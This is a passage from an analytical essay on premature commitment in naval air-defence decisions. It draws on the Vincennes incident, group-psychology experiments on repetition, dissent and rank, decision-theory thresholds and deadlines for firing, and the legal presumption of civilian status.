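Suppose the odds that an aircraft is hostile are 1 to 9, and an operator is four times as likely to report a fighter if the aircraft is hostile as if it is not. If he reports a fighter, the odds rise to 4 to 9. How much two more reports of a fighter should change the odds depends on what the people making them did before reporting.

| What the other two operators did | Odds of hostile | Probability |
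|---|---|---|
| Said nothing | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Repeated the first report without looking | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Glanced at a console, then repeated it | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| Examined separate sensors and reached the same view | 64 to 9 | 88% |

Operators who repeat a report without looking would say the same thing whether it was right or wrong, so each repetition has a likelihood ratio of 1. The third row is based on the assumption that an operator who glances at a console passes on 90 per cent of correct reports and 60 per cent of mistaken ones, which gives a ratio of 1.5. A captain hears the same words in the last three cases. If he assumes that everyone has examined a separate sensor when nobody has, he will be 88 per cent sure, although the evidence supports a probability of only 31 per cent.

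People tend to mistake one person's repetition of an opinion for wider support. Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, gave 177 students comments from a supposed focus group about preserving open land, and asked how strongly the whole group supported the idea on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.66 when one member had made one comment, 5.43 when one member had made three, and 6.22 when three members had made one each. One person repeating himself therefore had about half the effect of two more people joining in. The pattern was the same among the 137 students who correctly remembered how many people had spoken.

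Those students judged only how popular an opinion was. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, tested whether people believed the opinion itself. Their 240 participants read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. Some read one article on each side. Others read four optimistic articles and one pessimistic one, and the optimistic articles cited either four different experts or the same expert four times. Compared with the balanced pair, citing four experts raised confidence in the economy by 15 points out of 100, and citing one expert four times raised it by 13. Participants remembered well which experts the articles had cited, so forgetting does not explain the result.

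In a further experiment, half the participants said beforehand that articles with separate sources were more believable. Even in this half, agreement between articles with separate sources did not raise confidence significantly more than agreement between articles with a single source (20 points versus 14). But with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real difference of that size.

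The error nearly disappeared when the question was whether a bear had been on a school campus. Several independent witnesses raised confidence by 23 points, while several articles quoting the same witness raised it by only 4. Yousif and colleagues conclude that people mostly discount repetition when the claim is about something a person either saw or did not see. They also allow that participants may have had a reason to trust the much-cited economist, since several writers might have chosen him because he had the best arguments. Those writers would then be like the operators who glance at a console before repeating a report.

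Reports about a contact can be of either kind. "I have a military IFF reply" is like the bear example, and a captain who hears it three times may well ask who saw it. "He's attacking" is closer to an economic forecast. The captain also has to know that the reports share a source. The articles stated their sources, but a hurried voice report may not. *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* used a mock social media site. Independent and repeated claims had similar weight when participants saw only a few, but independent claims counted for more as the number grew. A crew with a few minutes may hear too few reports for that difference to appear.

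### How groups treat a dissenter

Repetition can spread an early guess even if nobody minds disagreement. A need for closure gives people a reason to dislike disagreement, because an answer that colleagues dispute may not last. Kruglanski reports that in the mock-jury experiment with the noisy printer, participants working in noise said they had a stronger desire to agree with their partner, whether or not they already had a firm opinion. People who want agreement can persuade the others, give way themselves, or disregard the views of anyone who disagrees.

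Kruglanski and Webster studied this last response in 1991 with groups of Israeli scouts, who had to choose between two settlements for a two-week working camp. One had swimming pools and tennis courts, and the other was a bare new settlement in the desert. The scouts overwhelmingly preferred the desert. In each group, the researchers recruited a member of average popularity to argue either for the preferred settlement or for the other one. The recruit spoke early in the discussion, late when the deadline was near, or equally late but after the researchers had postponed the deadline.

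The timing made no significant difference to how the scouts rated someone who agreed with them. Dissenters lost no significant standing if they spoke early, but lost a good deal if they spoke late, and most of all when the deadline was near. Late dissenters spoke at the same point in the discussion whether or not the deadline had been postponed, so the extra hostility near the deadline came from the shortage of time. But those with a postponed deadline had as much time left as the early dissenters and still lost standing, which suggests that people also resent an objection because it comes after a long discussion.

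In a second experiment, American students who favoured drug tests for athletes discussed a case with two of the researchers' assistants, one of whom argued against testing. The students rated this dissenter lower when the room was noisy. Noise might have lowered the ratings by making the students irritable, so Kruglanski and Webster ran the experiment again and let some groups decide by majority instead of consensus. This time noise lowered the dissenter's ratings only in the groups that needed consensus, whereas irritation should have lowered them in both kinds of group.

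This result limits what the experiments imply for a warship. A captain can fire without anyone's agreement, so an operator who objects cannot block the decision as a dissenting student could, and may provoke less hostility. He can still delay it if the captain stops to listen. The experiments also measured how much people liked the dissenter, but not whether they used his information. A crew can dislike a colleague and still check the altitude he mentions.

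### Who does the talking

De Grada, Kruglanski and colleagues (1999), in *Motivated cognition and group interaction*, filmed students playing managers who had to divide a bonus among deserving employees. One of their two studies compared ten groups of four, five made up of high scorers on the Need for Closure Scale and five of low scorers. Members of the high-scoring groups reported more pressure to conform, such as keeping objections to themselves so that the group could finish in time. Two observers who watched the films without knowing the groups' scores also saw more pressure in the high-scoring groups.

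The researchers then counted how often each person took the floor and how often they kept it when someone tried to interrupt. They divided the spread of these counts within each group by the group's average, so that a talkative group would not look unequal just because everyone spoke often. In the high-scoring groups, a few members accounted for more of the times someone kept the floor. Taking the floor was not significantly more unequal in these groups than in the others.

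Pierro and colleagues (2003), in *Autocracy bias in informal groups under need for closure*, repeated the comparison with 12 groups. In the groups that scored high on need for closure, members were less equal in both starting to speak and keeping the floor. Members whom observers rated as authoritarian and dogmatic controlled the conversation more in those groups, and other members saw this control as a sign of leadership. In another study, the researchers put groups under time pressure instead of selecting people by their scores, and communication again centred more on some members.

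Ten or twelve groups make a small sample, because members of a group influence one another and each group therefore counts as one observation. The same circle of researchers also ran both sets of studies. In the US Army experiment with small groups of soldiers, by contrast, need-for-closure scores did not correlate with when a group revised its assessment of a risk. A talkative, unequal group is not necessarily slow to change its mind, and it may do so faster if the dominant member notices the contrary cue.

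Stefano Livi's experiments, which Kruglanski also describes, bear more directly on how a first interpretation persists. Groups of three answered marketing questions about a new computer program, such as the likely age of its users. At first, two of the three were Livi's assistants, who agreed on low figures. After each round a newcomer replaced one member, so the assistants were soon gone. Over eight rounds, the groups working in noise stayed closer to the original answers than the groups working in quiet. Crews in a combat information centre change in a similar way at the end of each watch, and an incoming operator may inherit a label from someone he can no longer question.

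### What only one member knows

A team can also agree too soon because its members discuss only what they all know. Suppose the odds that an aircraft is hostile are even, and three operators have all noticed the same two hostile cues, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. Each operator also knows one harmless cue that the others do not, with a ratio of one-third. Working alone, each would put the odds of hostility at 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent. If they pooled everything, the two hostile cues would multiply the odds by 9 and the three harmless ones would divide them by 27. The odds would then be 1 to 3, a probability of 25 per cent.

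If the operators mention only the shared cues, they will all agree, and nobody will have a reason to reopen the question. A captain who treated their three opinions as independent would be about 96 per cent sure of an attack that is probably not happening.

In a series of studies from 1985 onwards, Garold Stasser and his colleagues found that groups mostly discuss what everyone already knows. In 1993, Webster tested whether a need for closure makes this worse. Groups of three chose between candidates for a student office, using 18 pieces of information that all members had and 18 that were each given to only one member. Each member's sheet favoured candidate A. The full set of information favoured candidate C, who had six points in his favour and two against, while A had four of each.

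To raise the need for closure, Webster gave the groups orange juice with a moderate dose of vodka, a low dose or none. The more alcohol the groups had drunk, the less they mentioned information that only one member had, and the less often they chose C. Alcohol made no significant difference among groups who expected to explain their decision to the experimenter. That expectation would not have made them less drunk, so impaired memory alone probably doesn't explain the effect. These groups may have made up for the impairment with extra effort, but then the other groups could also have done better if they had wanted to.

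Warship crews have an advantage over these groups. They deliberately divide the sensors among operators, so everyone expects colleagues to know different things, and some jobs require people to report what they see. But no such routine requires anyone to report a hunch that a track is behaving like an airliner. Speaking up is also not always enough, since an officer aboard Vincennes said that the aircraft might be commercial.

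### Rank under stress

Many writers on organisations expect a crisis to concentrate decisions at the top, with subordinates deferring more and leaders listening less. Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, tested both expectations with 78 men at a US Navy technical school. Each man worked with a partner he saw only on video, either a lieutenant who outranked him or a seaman he outranked. They judged which of two chequered patterns contained more white. The participant made a first choice, saw his partner's choice and then gave a final answer. The researchers arranged for the partner to disagree most of the time.

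Half the men expected tear gas to enter the room during the task. They also believed only their own final answers would count as the team's score. The table shows how often the men kept their first choice after a disagreement.

| Partner | No stress | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | 57.0% | 41.1% |
| Seaman | 73.3% | 59.5% |

Rank mattered in both conditions. Stress made the men give way more often, and about equally so whether their partner ranked above or below them. Subordinates deferred more, as the theory of centralised authority predicts, but the senior men also became more receptive, where the theory predicts they would become less so.

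Stressed people abandoned their first answers, which seems to contradict freezing as well. But the researchers had chosen patterns with no clear right answer, so the men had little reason to believe in their first choice. In that case the theory predicts seizing rather than freezing. Driskell and Salas suggest that the men may also have wanted to share the responsibility.

The researchers regard a receptive leader as generally a good thing, but that depends on whether what the leader hears is correct. The captain of the Vincennes listened to a false report that the aircraft was descending, and a more stubborn captain might have done better. In the experiment, neither answer was better than the other, so the navy students lost nothing by giving way. The experiment therefore cannot show whether stressed leaders become better at telling a useful correction from a mistake.

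Earlier evidence was mixed. In a 1958 experiment by Hamblin, groups accepted their leader's suggestions more readily under stress. In Torrance's studies of military teams, members deferred more under stress, but leaders also asked for more opinions. In a 1971 flight-simulator study, captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during the final approach, and a quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer did not take control. These first officers deferred to their captains, but the study does not by itself show that stress made them more deferential.

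Pierro and colleagues found that time pressure concentrates communication. This can be compatible with receptive leaders because the studies measured different things, and a leader can do most of the talking and still accept the answer someone gives him. Team size may also matter. Driskell and Salas suggest that a leader with one partner has nobody else to consult, while the leader of a larger organisation may turn to a few trusted subordinates. A captain with a crowded combat information centre could do the same, which would make it harder for operators outside that circle to correct him.

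Power could also move to whoever knows most. *The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams* (Xue, 2022) contrasts this with the idea that power moves to the leader. On a warship, the leader and the most knowledgeable person may be far apart in rank, because the person who best understands an odd IFF reply can be one of the most junior in the room.

### Deference to rank and deference to the first speaker

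When a crew adopts an early interpretation, it may be following the person of highest rank or the person who spoke first. In Driskell and Salas's experiment, every man chose before seeing his partner's choice, so the order was the same for lieutenants and seamen and only rank differed. Milanovich, Driskell and colleagues (1998), in *Status and Cockpit Dynamics*, removed speech and found that inexperienced pilots expected a captain to be more skilled than another crew member even when the two were described identically. Milanovich and colleagues attribute this to status generalisation, in which people treat a mark of standing, such as rank, as a sign of general ability.

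The studies by De Grada's and Pierro's groups show that influence can concentrate without formal rank, but they recorded who held the floor, not who offered the first interpretation. Livi's experiments did plant a first answer among equals, but his two assistants were also a majority, so newcomers may have followed the larger number rather than the earlier opinion. Kruglanski and Webster varied when a dissenter spoke, which is a different question.

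A cleaner test would keep the evidence the same and vary whether a senior or a junior officer identifies the contact, and whether that officer speaks before or after the others have formed a view. If rank is the main problem, a captain can reduce it by giving his opinion last. That will not help if people follow whoever speaks first, because the first speaker on a ship is often the junior operator who watches the sensor.

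The two kinds of deference can also act in sequence. A captain who has no view may adopt an operator's guess and mention "the fighter" in his next order. To everyone listening, the guess now has the captain's authority behind it, although he has added no evidence. The operator may also become more confident, because his captain appears to agree.

### Software as the first voice

A machine's classification may influence a team in the same way as the first interpretation voiced by a person, but this is an inference. The group experiments described here used human speakers, and the experiments on machine advice tested people who judged alone. The inference is plausible because a classification often arrives before anyone has spoken and appears on every console at once, so several operators may read and report it.

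Some of the social pressure to agree should be weaker when the first interpretation comes from a program. A program has no rank and cannot resent being contradicted, so an operator risks less by disagreeing with it than with his captain. But the experiment with X-rays of broken bones suggests that a crew will not necessarily discount a label just because a machine produced it.

How the crew passes on the software's label may matter a great deal. An operator who announces "system classifies the track as hostile" tells his colleagues where the judgement came from, and anyone who repeats it is clearly quoting the same source. If he announces only "track is hostile", they may assume that he has examined the track himself. An experiment could compare the two phrasings. It could also vary whether the software announces the label aloud before or after the operators give their own assessments.

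## When early commitment is the right decision

A supervisor's decision to fire early is premature only if more evidence would still have been worth the delay. A captain who waits for evidence he does not need may lose his ship, as the crew of USS Stark nearly did. Decision theory offers a way to calculate whether to wait, based on how likely the contact is to be hostile, how much harm each error would do, how accurate the next piece of evidence is, and how likely it is to come too late.

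### The threshold for shooting now

Suppose a captain has to decide at once and cannot learn anything more. Let p be the probability that the contact is hostile, F the cost of a mistaken shot, and M the cost of failing to stop an attack. If he shoots, he is wrong with probability 1 − p, so shooting costs (1 − p) × F on average. Holding fire costs p × M on average. Shooting is the better choice when the second figure is larger than the first, which is the case when

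p > F / (F + M)

If a missed attack and a mistaken shot are equally bad, a person deciding whether to shoot should do so when the probability of hostility is above 50 per cent. If a missed attack is three times as bad as a mistaken shot, the threshold falls to 25 per cent, and if a mistaken shot is three times as bad, it rises to 75 per cent.

With a threshold of 25 per cent, a captain should sometimes fire at a contact that is probably harmless. Suppose that firing on a harmless contact does 100 units of harm (F), that holding fire on a hostile one does 300 (M), and that the probability of hostility is 30 per cent. Firing then does 70 units of harm on average, and holding fire does 90. Many people will find this conclusion hard to accept, and several objections to the calculation start from it.

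### The value of one more look

Besides shooting or holding fire, a captain can usually look again before deciding. Suppose the contact has a 0.6 probability of being hostile, and the second look is 90 per cent accurate for both hostile and harmless contacts. Let q be the probability that, by the end of the look, it is too late to stop a hostile contact. The captain will shoot if the contact looks hostile and hold fire if it looks harmless. Waiting can go wrong in three ways.

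| What goes wrong | Probability | Average cost if F = M = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The contact is hostile and the look takes too long | 0.6 × q | 60q |
| The contact is hostile, there is still time, but the look is wrong | 0.6 × (1 − q) × 0.1 | 6 − 6q |
| The contact is harmless and the look is wrong | 0.4 × 0.1 | 4 |

The total loss from waiting is 10 + 54q, while the loss from shooting now is 40, so waiting is better until q reaches about 56 per cent. If M is 300, the loss from waiting rises to 22 + 162q and the loss from shooting now stays at 40, so waiting is better only until q reaches about 11 per cent.

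The same steps give a general formula for the limit:

highest acceptable q = (odds that the contact is harmless × F/M) − odds that the look is wrong

In the first case, the odds that the contact is harmless are 0.4 to 0.6, or 0.67, and the odds that the look is wrong are 0.1 to 0.9, or 0.11. The difference, 0.56, is the highest risk worth accepting for the look. If the look is only 70 per cent accurate and the errors are equally bad, this limit falls to about 24 per cent. If M is 300 at that accuracy, the limit is below zero, so the captain should not wait even if the look carries no risk. After a result of "harmless", the probability of hostility would still be 39 per cent, above his threshold of 25, so he would shoot whatever the look showed.

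The formula applies to a captain who would shoot if he did not look first. If he would hold fire anyway, he loses nothing by looking, because he was not going to stop the attack.

In the earlier example of an aircraft approaching at 450 knots, the crew's last chance to order a shot comes when the aircraft is 37.5 nautical miles away. For a one-minute look, q is close to zero at 70 miles and close to 100 per cent at 38. A captain who fires at 70 miles without taking that look has committed prematurely unless he is already nearly certain. Between those distances, q depends mainly on how sure the crew is of the missile's range and the aircraft's intended launch point.

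The calculation assumes that a shot fired in time always succeeds. If it succeeds only 80 per cent of the time, the benefit of shooting shrinks, and the threshold for shooting rises from 50 to about 56 per cent when the two possible errors are equally harmful. The calculation also assumes that waiting does no harm if the contact is harmless, but a crew that spends a minute on an airliner may neglect another contact. Finally, it assumes that the captain knows how accurate the look is and that the look provides evidence he has not already counted.

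### Sequential tests and deadlines

Real evidence usually arrives in a series, so the captain must choose after every cue whether to commit or wait. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test for such problems. The observer multiplies the likelihood ratios of the observations as they come in, accepts one hypothesis if the product reaches an upper limit, accepts the other if it reaches a lower limit, and otherwise makes another observation.

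The limits depend on how often he is willing to be wrong. If he accepts a 5 per cent chance of each error, they are about 19 and 1/19. Suppose each hostile cue has a likelihood ratio of 3 and each harmless cue a ratio of one-third. He can stop once he has seen three more cues of one kind than of the other, since 3 × 3 × 3 is 27, which exceeds 19. The test takes longer when the evidence is mixed. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

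Wald's limits stay the same throughout. With no deadline, someone 70 per cent sure after 20 observations is in the same position as someone 70 per cent sure after two, because the next observation carries the same penalty and is just as informative. Frazier and Yu (2008) added a deadline in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*. Their observer incurs a small penalty for each unit of time, a larger one for a wrong answer, and another if the deadline arrives before he has answered. They proved that he should require less evidence as time passes.

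The proof works backwards from the end. At the last opportunity, the observer should give whichever answer is more likely, because even a guess is better than missing the deadline. One step earlier, another observation is worthwhile only if he is close to undecided. At each earlier step he has more time to use what he learns, so he should keep observing over a wider range of beliefs. In simulations, the required evidence fell sooner when the deadline was more uncertain, because the deadline might come at any moment.

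The one-look formula shows a similar decline for a threat. The table gives the lowest probability of hostility at which the captain should fire rather than take a look that is 90 per cent accurate.

| Chance that the look takes too long (q) | Errors equally bad | Missed attack three times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 75% |
| 10% | 83% | 61% |
| 30% | 71% | 45% |
| 60% | 58% | 32% |
| 100% | 50% | 25% |

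A captain who demands near certainty at long range but accepts much less at the last moment is therefore being consistent. Firing with 60 per cent confidence that a contact is a threat may be right at 38 miles and wrong at 70.

Frazier and Yu assume that missing the deadline carries the same penalty whichever hypothesis is true. For a captain, only a hostile contact imposes a deadline, and he never has to commit to "harmless", since he can go on holding fire. They also assume that, until the deadline arrives, the chance of it arriving in the next moment never falls. That assumption fails if an attacker will launch either on reaching missile range or much later, after circling. Once the aircraft has come within missile range without launching, the captain can again require stronger evidence before he commits to "hostile".

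*Grab It Before It's Gone* (2025) analyses a problem in which an observer must work out whether a reward is good or bad, and the deadline for claiming it depends on which it is. When the deadline depends on the answer, the passage of time is evidence about the answer. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a hostile aircraft would have launched a weapon by now. If the aircraft hasn't launched one, a 60 per cent belief that it is hostile should fall to about 51 per cent.

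### Whether people adjust as the theory recommends

Most laboratory tests of falling thresholds ask participants to judge whether a cloud of moving dots is drifting left or right. Longer viewing gives them more evidence. Murphy, Boonstra and Nieuwenhuis (2016), in *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans*, gave 21 people this task with and without a deadline of 1.4 seconds. The penalty for missing the deadline was ten times the penalty for a wrong answer.

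Participants almost never missed the deadline. Their median response time fell from 1.19 to 0.70 seconds and their accuracy from 87 to 78 per cent. The researchers estimated that answers given right at the deadline were no better than guesses, as one would expect if people required almost no evidence by then. But participants gradually reduced the amount of evidence they required, whereas the best policy was to keep it nearly constant and reduce it steeply near the deadline. They also required less evidence from the start. Both adjustments made them commit earlier than they needed to.

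*Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* (Karşılar, Simen and colleagues, 2014) tested Frazier and Yu's predictions directly and did not confirm them. The ten participants had deadlines of 0.8 and 1 second. Accuracy declined only slightly in slower answers and stayed above chance near the deadline, and a model with a constant threshold could explain the decline. Contrary to the theory, participants who were worse at judging time did not lower their threshold sooner. The researchers suggest that such decisions may be too short for people to adjust their threshold partway through.

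Halfway through the experiment in Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making*, the experimenters began cancelling a small share of trials if the participant had not answered by a hidden deadline. The four participants became faster and less accurate. Their estimated decision thresholds fell over the course of each decision, more steeply after the change, and came close to the best policy. With such a small sample, the study shows that some people can adjust this way, but not that most people will.

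Those three groups had to infer thresholds from answers and response times. Kalburge, Dallstream and colleagues (2026) observed them in *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules*. Participants watched a pigeon wander across a screen towards one of two piles of seeds and could choose a pile at any time. The pigeon's position was the evidence, so its distance from the centre when a participant chose showed how much evidence that person required. In a group of 60, people required more evidence when a wrong choice cost them four coins than when it cost nothing. Those who required little evidence under one set of rewards also tended to require little under another, which suggests that people are hasty or cautious by habit, as well as responding to costs.

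In two other groups of 60, people adjusted their threshold to the quality of the evidence only when they could predict how it would change. When clear and unclear evidence alternated at random, they used about the same threshold throughout. A crew on a familiar patrol is closer to the first situation, and a crew facing a new opponent is closer to the second.

In one experiment in *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes* (2016), the best policy on hard trials was simply to answer immediately, because waiting provided too little information. By the end of the experiment, 12 of the 26 participants had not learned this.

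Kerstholt (1992), in *Decision making in a dynamic task environment*, used a task in which, unlike the moving-dots task, the situation worsened with delay. The paper gives the Vincennes incident as an example of this problem. Twenty students watched the fitness of an imaginary runner on a screen. A fall in fitness might have a physiological cause, in which case the runner would collapse without treatment, or the runner might recover without help. The students could ask for information about the cause, but this took time. Kerstholt varied the time pressure by making the runner's fitness fall by half a point, one point or two points a second.

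The students asked for information at about the same fitness level at every speed, although they should have asked earlier when fitness fell faster. This left them less time to act at higher speeds. They chose a treatment more quickly under pressure, 7.8 seconds after learning the cause at the highest speed compared with 12.7 at the lowest, but more runners still collapsed, mostly while the student was asking for more information. In a second experiment, students could save money directly and did ask earlier under pressure, but collapses increased just as much. Kerstholt (1994), in *Learning effects on strategy selection in a dynamic task environment*, adds that people in earlier work preferred to ask first even when treating the runner at once would have worked better.

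These students waited too long, which is the opposite of premature commitment. According to *Active information sampling in health and disease*, people gather too much information in some tasks and too little in others. The price of information may explain part of the difference. Healthy participants in *Hyperreactivity to uncertainty is a key feature of subjective cognitive impairment* bought too much when it was expensive and too little when it was cheap, and those in *The role of the human hippocampus in decision-making under uncertainty* also bought too much when it was expensive. Participants adjusted to the price, but not enough, and crews with the same tendency would check too little while a contact is far away and too much when it is close.

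Professionals sometimes hesitate too. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes "decision inertia" in emergencies, where ambiguity keeps responders from acting. *Tactical Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (St. John, Callan and colleagues, 2000) reports experiments in which less experienced US Marines more often chose to wait when the enemy's strength and position were uncertain, while uncertainty made no difference to experienced Marines. Waiting is a mistake only if it brings no useful information in time, so this preference alone does not show that the less experienced Marines chose badly.

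None of these results shows whether a need for closure causes early decisions. *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes* points out that any threshold is best for some set of penalties. A captain who fires on weak evidence may dislike uncertainty, or he may think a missed attack would be catastrophic. Only the dislike of uncertainty should also make him quick to accept, on weak evidence, that a contact is harmless.

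### Acting without closing the question

The captain can reach the threshold for shooting without being convinced. If he has to fire at 60 per cent, there is still a 40 per cent chance that he is wrong. He has as much reason as before to notice contrary evidence, which may still allow him to stop a second shot. The crew of USS Gettysburg fired at a second jet after destroying the first, so a fresh judgement between the two launches would have mattered.

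Most actions short of firing also do much less harm if the contact is innocent. Readying a missile launcher against an airliner does almost no harm, so a small probability of attack is enough to justify it. Preparation also makes waiting safer. If it cuts the time from order to interception from one minute to 30 seconds, the crew in the invented case can keep looking for another 30 seconds, while the aircraft covers nearly four miles.

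Cohen and colleagues describe an encounter near the Strait of Hormuz in which two Iranian F-4 fighters circled their airfield in widening loops until an American cruiser came within range of their weapons. On each loop, they locked their fire-control radar, which guides weapons, on the ship. The captain noted that his rules of engagement already allowed him to fire. But the jets were circling in daylight, in full view of the ship, and he concluded that they meant to harass him. He held fire and put the ship's defences on high alert in case he was wrong.

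An action can also produce evidence. In another case from the same interviews, a slow, low aircraft approached an Aegis cruiser from the direction of Iran without transmitting or answering IFF queries. The ship's air-defence officer could think of several reasons why an attacker might fly slowly, but the aircraft's behaviour contradicted some of them and the last seemed far-fetched. He delayed firing and pointed the ship's fire-control radar at the aircraft as a warning. The aircraft's crew immediately switched on the transponder and sent a reply identifying it as friendly.

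That warning was itself risky, because a pilot may take a radar lock as the start of an attack, just as the captain near Hormuz could have done. Preparing in ways the other side cannot detect avoids this problem but provides no new information. Preparation can also make firing feel like the natural next step. A captain can guard against that by stating in advance what evidence would make him stand down.

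### Who sets the cost of a mistaken shot

The calculation treats F and M as fixed, but the people who choose their values do not suffer equally from the two errors. A missed attack kills the captain and his crew, while a mistaken shot may kill foreign passengers who have no say in the decision. If the two errors are equally bad but the captain gives the passengers' deaths only a third of their proper weight, his threshold for firing falls from 50 to 25 per cent, even though the evidence is the same.

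In the Gulf, the airliner carried 290 people, and the attack on Stark killed 37. A captain who expected similar losses and valued every life equally would need to be about 89 per cent sure that a contact was hostile before firing. He might reasonably use a lower figure, because an attack could sink the whole ship and many harmless contacts carry far fewer people than an airliner. But he could not easily defend 25 per cent for those reasons alone.

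The captain does not have to choose F himself, because governments can set it through rules of engagement, with legal advice and without time pressure. This takes the decision away from someone who fears for his life, but a government also has more reason to protect its own sailors than foreign travellers. Cohen and colleagues found that less experienced officers thought mainly about saving their ship and destroying the enemy, while more experienced officers also considered the risk of an international incident and of damage to their own careers. These concerns raise F, but only to the extent that somebody will object to the deaths.

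### What the law requires in case of doubt

A more basic objection is that the law does not allow commanders to trade civilian lives against military ones in this way. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, attackers must presume in case of doubt that a person is a civilian, and that objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, are not military. They must also do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military. A captain who fires at a contact he considers 70 per cent likely to be civilian would struggle to reconcile this with these rules, whatever value he gives to M.

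The treaty gives no percentage, and governments disagree about how much doubt is enough. When Britain ratified it, it declared that the presumption about people applies only where substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information, and does not override his duty to protect his troops. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but since 2023 the Pentagon has told commanders in its *Law of War Manual* to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military targets.

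These rules fit an unidentified aircraft imperfectly. The treaty's rules on targeting deal mainly with attacks that affect civilians on land. At sea, the *San Remo Manual* of 1994, a non-binding restatement of the law by experts, exempts civil airliners from attack and includes a presumption that, in case of doubt, exempt aircraft are not helping the enemy's military action. But that presumption concerns how an airliner is being used, and a captain looking at a radar track may not know whether the aircraft is an airliner at all. He may also be acting in self-defence, where the test under his rules of engagement is whether the contact has shown hostile intent.

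The law and the calculation can be compatible if the law sets a minimum level of evidence and the calculation applies above it. They overlap most clearly on the duty to verify. If a check takes a few seconds and barely raises q, it is feasible in the legal sense and worth making under the calculation. The checks that the air-defence adviser aboard Vincennes omitted were of this kind. The law and the calculation conflict when the evidence is weak and there is no time for another check. The calculation may then favour a shot that the law forbids, and accepting the legal limit means accepting that some ships will lose men to attacks they might have stopped.

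### Exaggerated deadlines

A captain can justify almost any early shot by claiming that he had no time left. Suppose the two errors are equally bad and the true value of q is 20 per cent, but he believes it is 60 per cent. He shoots, with an average loss of 40, when waiting would have meant a loss of about 21. If a missed attack is three times as bad as a mistaken shot, he has to estimate the deadline more accurately, because even a small exaggeration can change his decision. With a true q of 5 per cent he should wait, but if he believes it is 15 per cent he will shoot.

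Cohen and colleagues found that less experienced officers typically took the official range of the enemy's weapon as their deadline. Once the ship was within that range, they stopped thinking and were ready to shoot. More experienced officers considered the range at which this enemy had launched in the past, the visibility, and what the pilot would have to do before launching, such as change altitude. In the invented case, a crew with good reason to expect a launch at 20 miles instead of 30 would gain 80 seconds, but would risk being wrong, because the enemy might use the full range this time.

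A need for closure could affect the estimate of how much time remains, as well as the belief in hostility. Someone who wants the question settled may be quick to accept that time has run out, and people can feel rushed even without a real time limit. Under the theory, uncertainty about a deadline is a sound reason to act sooner, so they could also use that uncertainty as an excuse to commit early.

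Crews can reduce the problem by estimating the deadline before a contact appears. During planning, a captain can decide not to fire on a certain type of aircraft beyond a given range unless it takes a specific step towards attacking. The experienced officers Cohen studied prepared tripwires of this kind and planned how to respond as quickly as possible if a contact crossed one. If the captain later claims he had no time, an investigator can check that claim against the range he chose in advance.

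### Whether probabilities are usable in combat

Officers in a combat information centre do not know the exact probability that a contact is hostile. Cohen and colleagues object that decision theory requires a complete list of hypotheses, observations and costs at the outset, whereas officers discover new ones as they go. They also point to evidence that people, including experts, are overconfident when they state probabilities, and that this can make them stop thinking too soon. Under the formula, if the errors are equally bad, an officer who thinks a contact is 95 per cent likely to be hostile has no reason to take a look that is 90 per cent accurate. If the true probability is 60 per cent and there is time, he should take it.

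Rough figures are sometimes enough. If the two errors are equally bad, the limit for q is 89 per cent when the probability of hostility is 50 per cent, and 32 per cent when it is 70. An officer who can say only that the probability is between 50 and 70 per cent should therefore still look again if q is below 30 per cent. Rough figures are less useful when a missed attack is three times as bad as the other error, because the limit then ranges from 22 per cent down to 3.

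The calculation is more useful to people who are not under time pressure. People who write rules of engagement can use it to see what level of evidence a rule implies, and those who set a classifier's criteria can check whether it will label contacts as hostile on weaker evidence than the crew should act on. Investigators can ask whether any plausible values would have justified the shot. Officers in combat need something simpler, such as the "quick test" that Cohen and colleagues teach, which is rough but needs no numbers. Its question about whether the situation is unusual may also alert an officer to a hypothesis missing from his calculation.

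## Whether accountability slows or hastens commitment

A captain weighing a mistaken shot against a missed attack may also think about what will happen to him after each. Psychologists define accountability as the expectation of having to justify one's judgements to others. This expectation could lead him to examine more evidence and look harder for objections before he commits. But if he fears blame for one particular error, he may simply choose the answer that avoids it, without learning any more about the contact. He will fire sooner if he fears blame for a missed attack, and hold fire longer if he fears blame for a mistaken shot.

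Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, use signal detection theory to separate these effects. They write about intelligence analysts, but the method also applies to a warship's crew. Suppose the crew gives each contact a threat score and fires if the score is above a threshold. Scores average 0 for harmless contacts and 2 for hostile ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for each group.

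| Effect of accountability | Crew fires above | Harmless contacts fired on | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| Fear of blame for a missed attack | 0.5 | 31% | 7% |
| Fear of blame for a mistaken shot | 1.5 | 7% | 31% |
| Better checks, which raise the hostile average to 3 | 1.5 | 7% | 7% |

An officer can err by firing on a harmless target or by failing to fire on a real threat. Fear of blame makes one error less likely but the other more likely, while better checks reduce both. Tetlock and Mellers argue that accountability can improve judgement only if it changes the information people use or how they process it. How long a crew takes to decide does not show whether this has happened, because an officer who holds fire for an extra minute may be checking the altitude or merely postponing a decision he could be blamed for.

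### Accountability before and after taking a position

In 1983 Philip Tetlock tested whether accountability weakens first impressions. Participants saw evidence from a murder case, with either the incriminating or the exonerating evidence first, and judged the defendant's guilt. Those who did not expect to justify their verdict showed a primacy effect: they were more likely to think him guilty if the incriminating evidence came first. Participants who knew from the start that they would have to justify their verdict were unaffected by the order and remembered more of the case.

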